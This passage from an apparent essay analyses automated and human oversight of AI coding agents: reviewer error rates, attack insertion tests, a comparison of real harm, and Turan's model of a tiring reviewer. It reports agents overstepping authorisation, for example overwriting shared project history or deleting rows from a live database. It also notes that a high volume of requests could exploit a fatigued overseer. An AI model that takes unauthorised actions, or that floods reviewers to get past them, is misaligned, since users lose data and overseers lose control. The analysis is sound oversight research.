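| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

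The second stage removes 95 per cent of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Raising the first stage's threshold instead would be a worse trade. If that stage blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it would miss about 40 per cent of the overeager ones, compared with about 17 per cent for the two stages together. By the usual formula, d′ is about 2.9 for the first stage and about 3.6 for the two together, so the extra reasoning seems to improve the reviewer's discrimination as well as making it more lenient. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

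Most false blocks never reach a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer wrongly approved an action, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

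Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, it missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent.

Anthropic also compared the automated reviewer with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer.

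These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred overall. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 263 of the automated ones. Both groups would contain about six harmful sessions, and the reviewer would have made no difference. If the systems flagged automated sessions less often than manual ones, the reviewer's advantage would be larger than the percentages indicate. A reader would need the share of sessions flagged in each mode to know which case applies.

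The users had also chosen their mode, since automated review was not yet the default. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison is encouraging and, unlike the 1,053-tester study, concerns real harm, but it can't show that the reviewer caused the difference.

### Filtering security alerts

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications since 2015, including 87 core studies. It divides the work into four stages: filters remove alerts that are almost certainly harmless, triage ranks the rest, correlation joins related alerts into one incident, and language models help analysts interpret and report what they find.

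The reviewed studies describe many sophisticated methods but offer little proof that the methods keep working in daily use. Only a few of the core studies tested a system in a working security centre, and most research on alert correlation used public datasets or simulations. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training filters on older alerts, testing them on newer ones, and reporting how performance declines over time, because a network and its attackers both change.

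In measurements from one large security centre, only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were connected with true attacks. At that rate, even a very good filter passes mostly harmless alerts and discards some real ones. If a filter received 100,000 alerts a day, removed 99 per cent of the harmless ones and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, analysts would get about 1,000 alerts, of which about 1 in 100 would be real. The filter would also discard a real alert every two days. This may not matter if the same attack sets off ten other alerts, but it does if the discarded alert was the only sign of the attack.

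### What remains for the person

An automated reviewer can reduce the number of actions a person has to check. If AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would block about 480, including 83 of the dangerous ones. A person who examined only the blocked actions would have a two-hundredth of the work, and one in six of those actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 among ordinary prompts.

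The reviewer allowed the other 99,500 or so actions, of which 17 are dangerous, or about 1 in 5,900. Dangerous actions are almost six times rarer here than before the review, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that a person checking these actions will be worse at finding them. These are also the cases that the model missed, and people in the 1,053-tester study rarely caught such cases either.

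Blocked actions also take more work to review than their number suggests. The automated reviewer has already cleared the obviously safe actions, so the person mostly sees cases that depend on what a user meant or who owns a file. Each may take several minutes and some knowledge of the project. A person who no longer handles the easy cases also gets less practice at recognising normal work.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

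If people get worse as they review more, then past some point, sending them more cases should let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) works this out for an approval system for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions, most of them difficult, and judged 83 to be dangerous. An automated guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person.

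The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then declines. If *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th and stays there. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer checks nearly half of them at this lowest level. About half of the dangerous actions would get through if they were spread evenly. In Turan's simulation, 57 per cent get through, which would fit if more of them came late in the sequence.

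A guard that escalates fewer actions leaves the reviewer less tired but lets some dangerous actions through without review. Turan tried every escalation threshold to find the best balance.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
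| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sends the reviewer 80 actions and lets through about 35 dangerous ones, compared with about 47 when everything goes to review. This result assumes that the reviewer gets fatigued. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a needless prompt, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

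Turan assumed the decline in the reviewer's catch rate and did not measure it in people. He describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption. If the reviewer instead caught 30 per cent of dangerous actions however many actions they had already reviewed, escalating everything would let the least danger through, because a dangerous action that the guard allowed would have no chance of being stopped. The case for escalating less therefore depends on how steeply the catch rate falls, and a low catch rate alone does not support it.

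The model also assumes that the reviewer never recovers after a break, and Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When he had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The model's weak guard also keeps the share of dangerous actions that get through high, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real system. If reviewers' performance does decline as the model assumes, someone who wants a harmful action approved could exploit a high volume of requests.

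Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate late in their sessions, which is consistent with a decline. But their rate started far below that of Turan's perfect reviewer, and the early and late rates come from different people. Turan proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers, which would need to plant several dangerous actions in each person's session.
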